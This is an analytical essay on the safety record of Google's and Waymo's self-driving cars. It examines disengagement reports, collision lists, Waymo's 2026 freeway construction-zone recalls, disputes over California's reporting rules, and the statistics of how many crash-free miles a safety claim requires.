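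The last of these is the least likely. Google once raced the car against employees on a track it had set up, and the car reliably beat them. Chatham thought the employees would have won eventually, and the car was only a Prius, but he took the result as proof of how precisely the software could steer. Because the car followed a path well, its failures usually came from the choice of path. Chatham's rule of keeping near the center of the lane could cause a failure by itself. In a lane 3 meters wide, a Prius in the center has about 60 centimeters on either side. If a parked car protrudes 40 centimeters into the lane, the Prius will miss it by about 20 centimeters unless the software treats the lane as partly blocked.

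Other people's behavior was harder to plan for than a parked car. Chatham called much of driving "social", and his main example was the four-way stop, where hardly anybody follows the rules. A car that waits until all the others have plainly given way can wait a long time, because drivers treat its hesitation as permission to go. The team made the car edge forward to test whether the others would let it through. If they stayed put, it could continue, and if one kept coming, it had moved so little that it could easily stop.

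Merging took the team a lot of time for a similar reason. A human driver can look at the driver in the next lane to see whether they have noticed, but the software had to signal the merge through the car's speed and timing, and judge from the other car's speed whether its driver had agreed. Motorcycles were another problem because in California they may ride between lines of cars. This could fool the sensors to some extent, probably because the motorcycle is so close to the cars on either side that its laser points are hard to separate from theirs.

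Given these difficulties, eight incorrect predictions in 424,331 miles is surprisingly few. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (automated driving systems), published in 2024, re-sorted companies' disengagement reports into its own categories. Prediction came first with about 24 percent of the reports, followed by planning with 21 percent and perception with 17. In Google's table, prediction accounts for about 2 percent.

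Different companies and later years explain some of the gap, but the headings probably explain a good part of it too. If someone runs a red light and the software did not expect it, Google could record a reckless road user, and someone else could just as fairly record a wrong prediction. The better label depends on whether an ordinary driver would have seen it coming. Google's two headings make up 9 percent of its reportable disengagements, and some of the 55 unwanted maneuvers may also have begun with a wrong prediction about another car. The department's researchers warned that the companies' descriptions were too limited to reveal root causes, so even the researchers' own headings cover only what the system failed to do.

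A car could be quite bad at the social side of driving without adding much to the total in Google's table, because Waymo did not have to report takeovers that only made the ride more comfortable or smoothed the flow of traffic. For example, a car that sits at a four-way stop while six others go ahead of it annoys other drivers but puts almost nobody in danger.

Reckless road users called for quick reactions more than courtesy. Chatham said Google's team had done very little work on evasive maneuvers, because people overestimate their skill at them and the usual advice is just to brake. Braking is reasonable in most emergencies, but it does not help a car that is about to be hit from behind.

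### Low counts for weather and roadwork

Weather accounts for 13 of the 341 disengagements and construction for three. These counts don't show how well Google's cars handled either one, because Google did not publish the number of miles they drove in those conditions.

A rough estimate of the miles driven in bad weather would be enough for the comparison. Weather was the stated cause of 3.8 percent of the disengagements. If less than 3.8 percent of the miles were in bad weather, the cars had more weather disengagements per mile in those conditions than disengagements of all kinds per mile overall. A share of 1 percent is plausible for cars that avoided heavy rain and snow during a drought. It would mean one weather disengagement every 330 miles in bad weather, compared with one of any kind every 1,240 miles overall. A share of 10 percent would mean one every 3,300 miles, which is quite good.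 If some failures in the rain were recorded as perception failures, the cars did worse in bad weather than either rate.

For construction, the break-even share is 0.9 percent. Roadwork could easily have made up less than that share of a test car's miles on ordinary streets in Mountain View. With only three events, any rate would also be very uncertain.

Test drivers could lower these counts further by acting early. If a driver takes the wheel 50 meters before a set of cones, the company has nothing to report unless its simulator finds that the car would have done something unsafe. In 2014, the car got stuck behind the cones on West Middlefield Road and needed a person to get past. A simulated version would probably have stayed there too, so the event may not have met California's definition.

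Delphi filed a report under the same rule, and an article posted by Consumer Watchdog lists poor lane markings, sun-blinded cameras, construction zones and erratic drivers as frequent causes of Delphi's disengagements. Google's cars got lane positions from a stored map, so they probably did have an advantage over Delphi's where the paint was worn. They are much less likely to have had one in construction zones, where the map was more of a handicap. Google may have encountered less roadwork, or reported fewer of the takeovers that roadwork caused.

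Keeping cars away from difficult conditions is a good safety measure, and Waymo still relied on it in 2026. That year it recalled its cars over flooded roads, and NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, recorded the interim remedy as updated maps and tighter weather limits on where the cars could operate. Such limits protect passengers immediately, but they reduce the number of weather failures without making the cars better at driving in water.

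### Construction zones from 2012 to 2026

Construction was a known weakness long before the three failures attributed to it were counted. During the Las Vegas test in 2012, Urmson had to take over at a partly blocked road. Two years later he said the team had made progress in handling road crews, but told MIT Technology Review, "I could construct a construction zone that could befuddle the car."

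Roadwork is hard because the stored map still shows the old lanes. Crews mark the new ones with small cones placed by hand, and a single cone doesn't show where a lane runs. The software has to recognize the line of cones, work out which side of it is open, and then give the cones priority over the map.

Urmson suggested that the engineers might simply not have gotten to problems like these yet, while other researchers expected the remaining problems to get harder and harder. By February 2017, Waymo (2017) listed construction zones among the complex tasks it had taught its cars to handle. The only evidence for this in the California figures is the two construction disengagements of the previous year, which have the same weakness as the earlier three.

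Waymo opened driverless freeway trips to the public in November 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA that July, describes cars entering freeway construction zones in April and May. One car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction.

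Waymo wrote that the software had wrongly put avoiding other hazards on the freeway first, had not recognized the construction zone, or both. In Google's 2015 table, failing to recognize the zone would count as a perception discrepancy. Entering a recognized zone to avoid something else would count as an unwanted maneuver, and the wrong priority that caused it as a software discrepancy. Both cases would also fit the table's construction zone category. Waymo did not choose between the two explanations, even in a formal recall after weeks of review.

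The closures in Phoenix were planned in advance, but the cars drove into them anyway. Part of Waymo's remedy was a better way of identifying planned closures, so the problem was apparently in getting the information to the cars or in making them act on it. Templeton guessed that road authorities would record nearly all roadwork before it began, and the Phoenix closures suggest that such records may not be enough. He also expected a confused car to pull over, which these cars did not do.

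Waymo updated the software on 3,871 cars in the second half of June. The new software recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Staff could also give more remote help to a car that had entered a zone. Public freeway trips began to return on July 29, first in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

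The remedy did not stop the incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. The next day a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. On November 11 California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the department said the incursions had continued despite the restriction and corrections that followed May 18. The order applied only to California, but Waymo extended the halt to its other cities.

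None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. Waymo did not state in the recall how many closures its cars had passed correctly, so the failure rate is still unknown, as it was in 2015. With a fleet of 4,488 cars, it may have been low. The DMV still had good reason to act without knowing the rate, because 15 of the 24 incidents counted in the two recalls happened on just three days. Human drivers who enter a closed lane by mistake mostly do so independently, but Waymo cars of the same generation run much the same software, so if one misreads a closure, the next is likely to misread it too. Repeated mistakes at the same closure are much more dangerous for the people working there than the same number spread over a year.

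The type of failure had also changed. In Las Vegas and on West Middlefield Road, the car stopped or hesitated in front of the blocked lane and a person had to get it moving, whereas in 2026 the cars kept going. The older software may have been more cautious, or it may have been just as likely to drive into a blocked lane but test drivers took over first. Stopping is also a much worse choice on a freeway than on a city street, so the engineers had reason to make the newer software less willing to stop.

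As of November 30, the only remedy for the new recall was keeping the cars off freeways. The DMV's order covers driverless operation and testing. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that Waymo will continue testing with trained specialists on board.

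## Counting the crashes

Google's first monthly report (Google, 2015) lists 12 collisions involving its test cars between 2009 and the end of May 2015. Two of them had happened by August 2012, when Google wrote that there had not been "a single accident under computer control". That claim could still be accurate, because a person was driving in both, according to the list. Judging the claim requires knowing, for each collision, who was driving, who hit whom, who was at fault and who learned of it at the time.

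| Date | Who was driving | What happened, according to Google |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | person | Prius stopped at a traffic light; another car hit it from behind |
| August 2011 | person, on an errand | Prius ran into the back of a car stopped in traffic |
| October 2012 | computer | Prius stopped at a traffic light; another car hit it from behind |
| December 2012 | person | Lexus passing emergency vehicles on a highway; another car hit it from behind at 20 to 25 mph |
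| March 2013 | computer | Lexus on a freeway at 63 mph; a car in the next lane veered into its side |
| October 2013 | person | Lexus slowing to a stop, at 2 mph; another car hit it from behind |
| March 2014 | computer | Lexus stopped in highway traffic; a car that had itself just been hit ran into its back |
| July 2014 | person | Lexus waiting to turn right; another car hit it from behind |
| February 2015 | computer, then person just before impact | a car rolled through a stop sign into the side of the Lexus |
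| April 2015 | computer | Lexus starting a right turn on red, under 1 mph; the car behind hit it at about 5 mph |
| April 2015 | computer | Lexus stopped at a red light; a passing car's mirror brushed a sensor |
| May 2015 | computer | Lexus stopped at a red light; another car hit it from behind at about 1 mph |

The 2012 claim stopped being true two months after Google made it, when a car hit a Prius that was driving itself and had stopped at a light. Google later changed its wording. *Things to know about accidents involving self-driving cars* (Pritchard, 2015) quotes a Google spokeswoman, Katelin Jabbari, who in May 2015 described more than 700,000 autonomous miles "without causing a single accident". The 2012 wording excludes collisions in which a person was driving the test car, and the 2015 wording excludes those that somebody else caused. Of all the collisions on the list, six would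 count under the 2012 wording and none under the 2015 wording.

### Who was driving at the moment of impact

Google evidently classified a collision by who had control when the cars touched. In February 2015 a Lexus was driving itself along El Camino Real in Mountain View when another car rolled through a stop sign on a side street. The software started to brake, the test driver took control, and the other car then hit the Lexus. Google counted this as a collision in manual mode. It counted as autonomous a March 2013 collision in which the driver grabbed the wheel at the time of impact.

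The rule makes little difference in these two cases, because another driver was to blame in both. It would matter more if the software steered toward another car and the test driver grabbed the wheel half a second too late. Google would then record the collision as manual, although the test driver had only tried to prevent it. The rule could keep some of the software's worst mistakes out of the record of crashes in autonomous mode. Google's list contains no clear example, but an outsider would need the car's logs to recognize one.

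### The car at the traffic light

The May 2010 collision became public that October. Google's engineers told The New York Times that the project's only accident had happened when another driver hit a Google car stopped at a light. Slashdot's *Google Secretly Tests Autonomous Cars In Traffic* quotes the Times passage. When Google made its no-accident claim in 2012, a writer quoted on Slashdot noticed the mismatch and guessed that the company was ignoring accidents that were other people's fault. Google's 2015 list gives a different reason, that a person was driving the Prius. This explanation fits the 2012 wording exactly, but Google published it five years after the collision and released no log to support it.

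Former Google executives later described a more serious crash at a traffic light. Salon's *Google engineer triggered self-driving car accident that went unreported* (2018) retells their account, which first appeared in The New Yorker. One of the first test cars, nicknamed KITT, could not tell a yellow light from a red one and braked suddenly, and a pickup truck ran into it. Two Google employees in the car later sought medical treatment, and the damage was so bad that the company permanently retired KITT. One former executive said the pickup's driver had no license and asked Google not to contact insurers.

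Salon gives no date for this crash. It could be the May 2010 crash, but then the accounts conflict about whether a person or the computer was driving, and if the executives are right, the 2012 claim was false when Google made it. It could also be the October 2012 collision, in which the computer was driving a Prius. In that case the accounts agree that the computer was driving, but Google's description of a car "stopped at a traffic light" omits the sudden braking that caused the crash. If it was neither, Google's list is incomplete.

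Google told The New Yorker that it had submitted a report on the KITT collision and that everyone had left the scene "on their own accord". This doesn't contradict the executives, since the two employees sought treatment later. In nearly all the entries in its 2015 list, Google likewise wrote only that nobody reported injuries "at the scene", which could leave out injuries such as whiplash that often begin to hurt hours later.

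### The five-car collision of August 2011

In August 2011 a Google Prius ran into the back of another Prius near the company's headquarters. The public learned of it because the car blog Jalopnik published a photograph. A Google spokesperson said a person had been driving manually, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google self-driving car gets in accident*. CBS News' *Google self-driving car crash caused by human error* quotes an e-mail in which Google regretted that its driver had "caused a minor accident" and was grateful that nobody was hurt.

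A witness, Tiffany Winkelman, described a larger crash in NBC Bay Area's *Google Blames Human for Robot Car Crash*. She said she heard "a huge screeching noise" and that Google's Prius hit the other Prius, which hit the Honda Accord her brother was driving. Her brother's car then hit a second Accord, which hit a third Prius. Google's spokesman, when asked, said he didn't know how many cars were involved. The 2015 list mentions only the car that Google's Prius hit, and adds that the employee was running an errand, not testing the technology.

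Both descriptions can be accurate, because Google's covers only the first impact. But a reader of the list would not suspect that the one collision Google's driver caused had probably damaged four other cars. The errand explains why a person would have been driving, and the witness's account doesn't contradict that, since a bystander can't see whether a person or a computer is braking. The car's log would show which one was driving, but Google did not publish it.

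One employee's mistake on an errand can't show that robots drive much better than people, though Nextgov's *When Google Self-Driving Cars Are in Accidents, Humans Are to Blame*, a reprint from The Atlantic, treated this crash as an example of that. The case is weaker still because, according to Google's list, other drivers were at fault in the other five collisions that happened while its staff were driving.

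### The 2011 freeway drive

The most serious reported event is missing from Google's list. It became public in October 2018, when Charles Duhigg described it in The New Yorker, based on interviews with former Google executives and others. The Truth About Cars' *Freeway Spinouts and Injuries* (2018) and Salon quote his account at length.

In 2011 Isaac Taylor, a Google executive, learned that while he was on paternity leave, Anthony Levandowski had modified the cars' software to take them on forbidden routes. They argued loudly. Levandowski then offered to show Taylor why he had done it, and they set off in a self-driving Prius with Levandowski as the safety driver.

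On a freeway, the Prius passed an on-ramp just as a Toyota Camry was trying to merge, and the two cars continued side by side at speed. The Camry's driver swerved onto the right shoulder, then veered left, apparently to avoid a guardrail, and spun across the freeway into the median. Levandowski swerved hard to miss it, injuring Taylor's spine so badly that he eventually needed several operations. The two men did not go back to check on the other driver, and nobody told the police that software had contributed to the crash.

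Duhigg wrote that a human driver could easily have let the Camry in by slowing down. If the Prius had slowed by 5 miles an hour, it would have dropped back about 11 meters in five seconds, probably enough for the Camry to move in ahead of it. His sources said the software wasn't prepared for the situation.

Google does not deny that the event happened. Its spokesperson called it "an unfortunate single-car accident" and blamed the other driver for not yielding, according to Salon. This may well be correct under traffic law, because a driver entering a freeway normally has to yield to the cars already on it. But a car can contribute to a crash without breaking a rule or touching anyone. The software failed here by the broader test Google used in its 2015 disengagement report, which counted a simulated contact against the software if a human driver could reasonably have avoided it.

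Whether the event counts also depends on how one defines an accident. KQED's *Anthony Levandowski* calls it a near-crash, presumably because the Prius hit nothing. Levandowski sent colleagues a video with the subject line "Prius vs. Camry" and defended the drive as a valuable source of data. But the people in both cars had a real accident, and Google's position that no injuries had resulted from its testing holds only if this one is left out.

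The other newsrooms' reports retell Duhigg's, so they don't independently confirm it. Jalopnik's *The Engineer In The Google Vs. Uber 'Stolen Tech' Case* adds no new witness. Google refused to show Duhigg the video or tell him exactly when and where the crash happened, which makes it hard to look for a police report or the Camry's driver. Nobody has published that driver's account. Duhigg did not name the people who described the software's behavior, and some of them may have had grievances from the later lawsuit between Google's self-driving company and Uber, which had hired Levandowski. Still, the spokesperson's reply confirms the Camry's crash, and Duhigg's sources are unlikely to have invented a spinal injury requiring surgery for a named colleague.

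The former executives also spoke of more than a dozen accidents, at least three of them serious. Google's list has eight collisions before September 2014, when California began requiring companies to report them. If the executives were counting only collisions, and over the same period, at least five are missing from Google's list. But they may have included events without contact, like the Camry's crash, and they did not publish a list to compare with Google's. One former senior executive said there had been many occasions when "something happened because one of our cars drove erratically but never hit anyone". Even an honest count of collisions wouldn't include such events.

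Google has a partial defense, since the route was forbidden and the company had not approved the software for it. But the drive took place on a public freeway with one of the project's leaders at the wheel. According to Salon, he kept his position and continued to take cars on unofficial routes. If Google counted the miles from such drives in its total, it should have counted their consequences too, but it's not known whether it did.

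### The dispute over California's reporting rules

In 2014, while California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was drafting rules for testing self-driving cars, Google tried to narrow what companies would have to report. Ron Medford, the project's safety director, asked the DMV to require reports only of accidents "involving vehicles operated in autonomous mode" and to delete the section on disengagements. Harris obtained the correspondence through public records requests and described it in Quartz.

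One of Medford's reasons was that a crash with a person driving reveals little about the software. He wrote that most disengagements were harmless, and that a new feature could make them more frequent even if it made the car safer overall. He also argued that test drivers might feel pressure to avoid taking over if the company had to report every instance, that the DMV lacked the engineers to interpret the data, and that publishing it could reveal valuable secrets to competitors. GM, Chrysler, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz also questioned the need to report every takeover.

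The DMV wanted the disengagement reports, including the location and weather, to help it design driving tests for the cars that companies would eventually sell to the public. It wanted reports of all crashes because some might happen while a car was switching into or out of autonomous mode, and because crashes with a person at the controls would provide a baseline.

Google was right that most disengagements revealed little, and the DMV addressed this objection by limiting disengagement reports to technology failures and takeovers needed for safety. But it refused to narrow the crash reports. Google noted "with some disappointment" that the DMV had not adopted the vast majority of its comments.

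The DMV's case for complete crash reports proved stronger than Google's case for limiting them. Google's proposal would have excluded half the collisions on its 2015 list, including the only one its own driver caused. It would also have excluded the February 2015 collision, in which the software was driving until just before the impact, although this was the sort of case the DMV had in mind. A more basic flaw was that Google would have decided which crashes were autonomous and reported only those, so outsiders couldn't have checked its classifications.

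Knight Science Journalism described the request as part of a wider pattern. Google had chosen the route for its Nevada test, and Medford had also proposed that California accept computer simulations in place of tests on private tracks or closed roads. He argued, correctly, that a simulator could test the software in far more situations than a track could, but this would have left even more of the evidence under the company's control.

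### How eleven accidents became public in May 2015

The new rules took effect in September 2014, and within eight months they led to the disclosure of much earlier collisions. Justin Pritchard of the Associated Press learned that companies had reported four accidents to the state, three involving Google's cars and one involving a car from the parts supplier Delphi. *Self-driving cars getting hit in California* (Pritchard, 2015) reports that Google at first admitted only to "a handful of minor fender-benders". After the story appeared on May 11, Urmson disclosed that Google's cars had been in 11 accidents since 2009. He described all of them as minor, with "light damage, no injuries", and wrote that "not once was the self-driving car the cause of the accident."

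Until then, outsiders had believed there were far fewer crashes. In 2014 Harris wrote in Quartz that the cars had been in nothing worse than one fender bender, with a person driving. According to Pritchard, Urmson told reporters in May 2014 about three accidents, but Google's later list has seven up to that date. Three of the seven happened in autonomous mode, so Urmson may have been counting only those. If so, either the reporters weren't told or they left it out.

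*California reveals details of self-driving car accidents* (Pritchard, 2015) reported that the DMV learned of the eight older collisions only in a conference call with Google in April 2015. Google may not have broken the law by not disclosing them earlier. Before September 2014, like any California driver, it only had to report accidents with more than $750 of damage. A spokeswoman could not say whether the company had filed such reports. She also could not estimate the damage, because Google repaired its cars in-house and received no bills.

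At least one of the eight crashes probably caused $750 or more in damage. In December 2012, a car rear-ended a Lexus at 20 to 25 miles an hour, and the August 2011 crash involved five cars if the witness was right. The duty to report a crash does not depend on who repairs the car, and damage to the other vehicles may also count. The DMV said it could not search its records without dates and locations, which Google had not given it.

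Google's founders and the DMV both resisted releasing the accident reports themselves. Sergey Brin told shareholders in June that a car had just hit another Google vehicle at a traffic signal, bringing the total to 12. He added that "we don't claim that the cars are going to be perfect", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google founder defends accident records of self-driving cars* (2015). Fortune (2015) reported that he explained the earlier silence as a way to protect the identities of the people involved. Privacy is a reason to remove names, but it doesn't explain why the company had not published even the number of accidents.

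Two days after the meeting, Google published the 12 summaries. *Google releases more details on self-driving car accidents* (2015), an Associated Press story, noted that Google and the DMV were still withholding the official reports. After the AP argued that the department was misapplying the confidentiality law, the DMV released six reports on June 18 with the personal details blacked out. Five concerned Google's cars. The companies had written the reports, which added little beyond the times and the makes of the other vehicles. The Delphi crash was the only one that police confirmed investigating.

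Google's statement that its software had caused none of the accidents therefore relied almost entirely on the company's own descriptions of them. Those descriptions are believable for most of the six autonomous collisions, because a driver who hits a car waiting at a red light is nearly always to blame. Pritchard (2015), in *Google acknowledges 11 accidents with its self-driving cars*, called "cause" the key word in the company's claim. The claim addresses blame, but not whether different driving would have avoided some of the collisions.

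### Why so many cars hit them from behind

Eight of the 12 collisions were rear-end collisions. Consumer Watchdog suggested that the cars might stop more quickly than other drivers expected. Insurance Journal's *Google to Issue Monthly Reports on Self-Driving Car Accidents* (2015) reports that a Google spokeswoman called this erroneous because most of the cars had been standing still. The list supports her claim, since five of the eight cars were stopped. But a car that braked abruptly and stopped a second before impact would also count as stopped, and most of the summaries don't give the time between stopping and being hit.

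Better evidence is that a person was driving in four of the eight rear-end collisions, so the software's braking can't explain those. Google's staff drove the cars almost as far as the computer did, which suggests that much of the problem was time spent in traffic. In TechRadar's *Dear humans, please stop crashing into Google's self-driving cars*, Urmson said the cars were getting hit more often because they now did most of their driving on surface streets, where cars stop constantly and other drivers are often distracted. The odd-looking equipment on the roof, which was there whether a person or the computer was driving, may also have distracted other drivers.

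The four remaining collisions give limited support to the theory of cautious braking. In March 2014 another vehicle first hit the car behind the Lexus, so the Lexus's own driving is an unlikely cause. In May 2015 the Lexus was waiting behind other traffic at a red light. The October 2012 entry gives too little detail to judge, unless it describes KITT, in which case the software's braking was a direct cause.

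The clearest example of caution is the right turn of April 2015. The Lexus stopped for a red light, crept forward for a better view, and stopped again for an approaching car. It was barely moving when the driver behind, who was also turning right, ran into it. Drivers in that position tend to look left for a gap in traffic and assume the car ahead has gone. The Lexus did nothing wrong, and a careful person might have driven the same way, but stopping twice before a turn gives the driver behind two chances to make that mistake.

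How hard a car brakes can affect whether it is hit from behind, even when the following driver is entirely at fault. In an invented but realistic example, two cars are traveling at 30 miles an hour, 15 meters apart, and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. That driver needs about 35 meters to stop, including 20 before braking begins. If the first car brakes gently and takes 30 meters to stop, the second has 45 meters and stops safely. If the first car brakes hard and stops in 13 meters, the second has only 28 and hits it. The second driver is following too closely in both cases, and the police would probably blame that driver for the crash, but it happens only when the first car brakes hard.

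On July 1, 2015, a Google Lexus approached a green light in Mountain View with traffic backed up on the far side. The Lexus and the two cars ahead of it stopped short of the intersection to avoid blocking it, and another car hit the Lexus from behind. Matthews (2015) reported these details in *A Google self-driving car was rear-ended once again*, drawing on a post by Urmson. The impact speed was 17 miles an hour, according to *Google Cites Human Error in Driverless-Car Collision*. The two human drivers ahead had also stopped, so the Lexus's caution was hardly peculiar to a self-driving car, though stopping at a green light may surprise the driver behind.

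Researchers at the University of Michigan also concluded that year that self-driving cars had not been at fault in their crashes. Techdirt's *Self-Driving Cars Have Twice The Accidents* (2015) quotes an article that blamed inattentive or aggressive drivers who were not used to cars that always obeyed the rules. Google's list includes two collisions in which a car driving itself was hit from the side, so Michigan Public's *Driverless cars in twice the accidents* (2015) was wrong to report that the cars had been hit from behind every time. The researchers could show who had hit whom, but proving that the self-driving cars' caution had contributed would require each car's speed in the seconds before impact and the distance to the car behind.

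Google had that information in its logs and could have published it with the names removed. The question is still open for Waymo's cars. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a collision in Phoenix in December 2025, in which a Waymo braked and changed lanes for a dog and another vehicle hit it from behind. The article raises sudden braking as a possible factor, but the published description isn't detailed enough to establish it.

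### The bus

By January 2016 the number of accidents had reached 17, and Google still maintained that it had never been at fault, according to Fortune (2016). That changed on February 14, after more than 1.4 million autonomous miles. A Lexus driving itself on El Camino Real moved to the right side of a wide lane to prepare for a right turn, but sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way. It waited for some vehicles to pass, then began moving back toward the center of the lane. A public bus was coming up from behind at about 15 miles an hour, and the Lexus, going less than 2, drove into its side. Nobody reported an injury.

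Google wrote in its monthly report for February that "we clearly bear some responsibility", because the collision would not have happened if its car had not moved. The software had predicted that the bus would slow down or let the Lexus in. Google said it had since studied thousands of variations of the collision in its simulator and changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield.

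The test driver had seen the bus in the mirror and made the same wrong prediction as the software, so he did not take over. A test driver is a good safeguard against mistakes that look wrong to a person, but a much weaker one against mistakes that people would also make. Because he left the software in control until the impact, the collision counted as autonomous. If he had grabbed the wheel just before impact, Google would have recorded it as a collision in manual mode under its rule.

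## Working out how many miles a safety claim needs

To judge how much Google's record before the bus collision proves, we need to know how far an ordinary driver could expect to go without a crash. Crashes are rare, so even a bad driver can drive a long way without one by luck.

### The chance of a clean record

Suppose a car crashes on average once every *r* miles, and every mile carries the same risk, whatever happened in the miles before it. The chance of getting through one mile without a crash is 1 − 1/*r*. To get through *m* miles, the car has to succeed *m* times in a row, so its chance is that number multiplied by itself *m* times. When *r* is large, the result is almost exactly:

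```
chance of no crash in m miles = e^(−m/r)        (e is about 2.718)
```

A car that crashes on average once every 100,000 miles has a 37 percent chance of driving 100,000 miles without a crash, and a 5 percent chance of driving 300,000 miles without one.

Smith used this method in March 2012, in his essay objecting to the project's early claims. By his rough estimate, the United States had 11 million crashes in 2009, half of them reported to the police, averaging 1.7 vehicles each. That makes 18.7 million crashed vehicles in three trillion miles of driving, or one per 160,000 miles.

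Smith then worked out how far Google's cars would have to drive without a crash before an average driver had only a 1 percent chance of doing the same. Setting the formula equal to 0.01 gives a distance of 4.6 times *r* (4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100). Smith got 725,000 miles. His rounded inputs give about 737,000, so he presumably used more precise ones, but the difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty in the crash total. For fatal crashes he got 300 million miles, which corresponds to one vehicle in a fatal crash every 65 million miles.

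### What Google's totals could show

The table applies the formula to three of Google's published mileage totals. The last column gives the highest crash rate that a crash-free record of that length cannot rule out at 95 percent confidence. This rate is one crash per N miles, where N is the distance divided by 3 (about the natural logarithm of 20).

| Autonomous miles | Published | Chance that an average driver has no crash | Worst rate still possible after a clean record |
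|---|---|---|---|
| 140,000 | October 2010 | 42 percent | one per 47,000 miles |
| 300,000 | August 2012 | 15 percent | one per 100,000 miles |
| 700,000 | April 2014 | 1.3 percent | one per 234,000 miles |

Google announced 300,000 miles with no accident under computer control, a distance that about one average driver in seven would also cover without a crash. The record was also compatible with a car that crashed once every 100,000 miles, 60 percent more often than Smith's average. Stanford CIS's *Google's Self-Driving Cars* reproduces a press comment from the time that cited Smith and called the sample "not all that big". If the crash that destroyed the test car KITT happened before August 2012 with the computer driving, as the former executives' account allows, the record was even weaker, because an average driver has one crash or none in 300,000 miles 44 percent of the time.

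Google never had the clean record that the 700,000-mile row assumes. According to its own list, three of its cars had been in collisions while driving themselves by April 2014. Other drivers were to blame for all three, but the collisions still count because Smith's human rate includes every vehicle in a crash, even one that somebody else hit. An average driver would be expected to have about 4.4 such collisions in 700,000 miles, and would have three or fewer 36 percent of the time. With three collisions, the worst rate still possible is one per 90,000 miles, slightly worse than after 300,000 clean miles.

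Google's later claim, that its cars had not *caused* an accident, should be compared with the rate at which people cause accidents. If exactly one driver is to blame for each of Smith's 11 million crashes, people cause one every 273,000 miles, and an average driver has an 8 percent chance of driving 700,000 miles without causing any. This is moderately good evidence for the cars, if we accept Google's account of who was to blame and ignore the role of the test drivers.

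*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95 percent confidence means a car worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of driving so far without a failure. The probability that the car is better than the limit also depends on what one had reason to believe beforehand, so it need not be 95 percent. For example, an optimist and a skeptic might both think that a car is either perfect or exactly as safe as the average driver. The optimist gives each possibility an even chance, while the skeptic gives the perfect car a 10 percent chance. After 300,000 miles without a failure, the optimist should be 87 percent sure that the car is perfect, and the skeptic 42 percent sure.

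### Which miles count

Smith required that the 725,000 miles be representative of American driving and that the cars drive them "by themselves". Google's miles met neither condition, so the percentages in the table are too favorable to the cars.

Google said that about 10,000 of its first 700,000 autonomous miles were on city streets. Even with no crashes in those 10,000 miles, the true rate could still be as high as one crash per 3,300 miles. The other 690,000 miles don't improve that limit, because they provide almost no evidence about how the cars handle cyclists or four-way stops. They also need a stricter human comparison, since people crash less often on freeways. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) makes a similar adjustment when it repeats Smith's calculation for heavy trucks. Trucks have professional drivers and cover much of their distance on freeways,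 so an automated truck would need 2.6 million crash-free miles instead of 725,000.

The test drivers' help matters even more. When Smith wrote, the only miles known to be free of intervention were the 1,000 from 2010. Those miles rule out only a crash rate above one every 330 miles, a standard almost any car would meet. At the rate of simulated contacts in Google's 2015 report, one every 32,600 miles, the software would have had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of driving 300,000 miles without a collision if no test driver had intervened, and the 2012 software was presumably no better.

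The formula also assumes that crashes are independent, but cars running the same software can make the same mistake, as Waymo's did at the freeway closures of 2026. If a hypothetical fleet averaged one crash every 160,000 miles, but its crashes always came in groups of five, the groups would be 800,000 miles apart on average, and the fleet would have a 69 percent chance of driving 300,000 miles without a crash. If the crashes were independent, the chance would be 15 percent. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence for a fleet of cars running the same software than for the same number of different people.

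### When the software changes

The cars that finished the 700,000 miles were not running the software that had started them. Google described one small change in its monthly report for January 2016. To make left turns more comfortable for passengers, the engineers adjusted the angle at which the cars took them. They then gave the new software the usual replay check, which by then covered the project's entire driving history of more than two million miles. (The autonomous total was then about 1.4 million, so the history must have included miles that people drove.)

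According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test miles support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that drove them. If the software relies on machine learning, miles driven by earlier versions are unlikely to help, because nobody can explain the models well enough to know what an update changed. On this strict view, if Google had driven its 700,000 miles with seven successive versions, 100,000 miles each, only the last 100,000 would count. Even without a crash, those miles would not rule out a crash rate of one per 33,000 miles.

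The strict view discards too much evidence, though. If no update ever made the car less safe, the newest version is at least as safe as the average of all the versions, so any upper limit that the total mileage puts on the average risk also applies to the newest version. This argument depends on how sure one can be that the updates did no harm. Google's replays give some confidence, but they can reveal harm only in situations that the cars had already recorded.

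Zhao and colleagues calculated how much this doubt costs. They imagined a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, and an assessor who was already 90 percent confident, before any road test, that it was a hundred times safer than human drivers. These miles are just enough to show, at 95 percent confidence, that the car is no deadlier than people. Then the company updates the software. The further miles required, again without a death, depend on the assessor's confidence that the update did not make the car worse:

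| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| certain | none |
| 99 percent | about 19 million |
| 80 percent | about 170 million |

The last row requires 170 million miles, more than the original car needed when it started from nothing, because the method uses the least favorable assumptions that fit the assessor's stated beliefs. Here, that means assuming the old version was nearly perfect and the new one just misses the target. Clean miles by the old version are consistent with this assumption, so only miles driven by the new version can provide evidence against it. The assessor also lacks the 90 percent confidence in the new version that they had in the original design. An assessor with equally good reasons to trust the new design could start again and require only 69 million miles.

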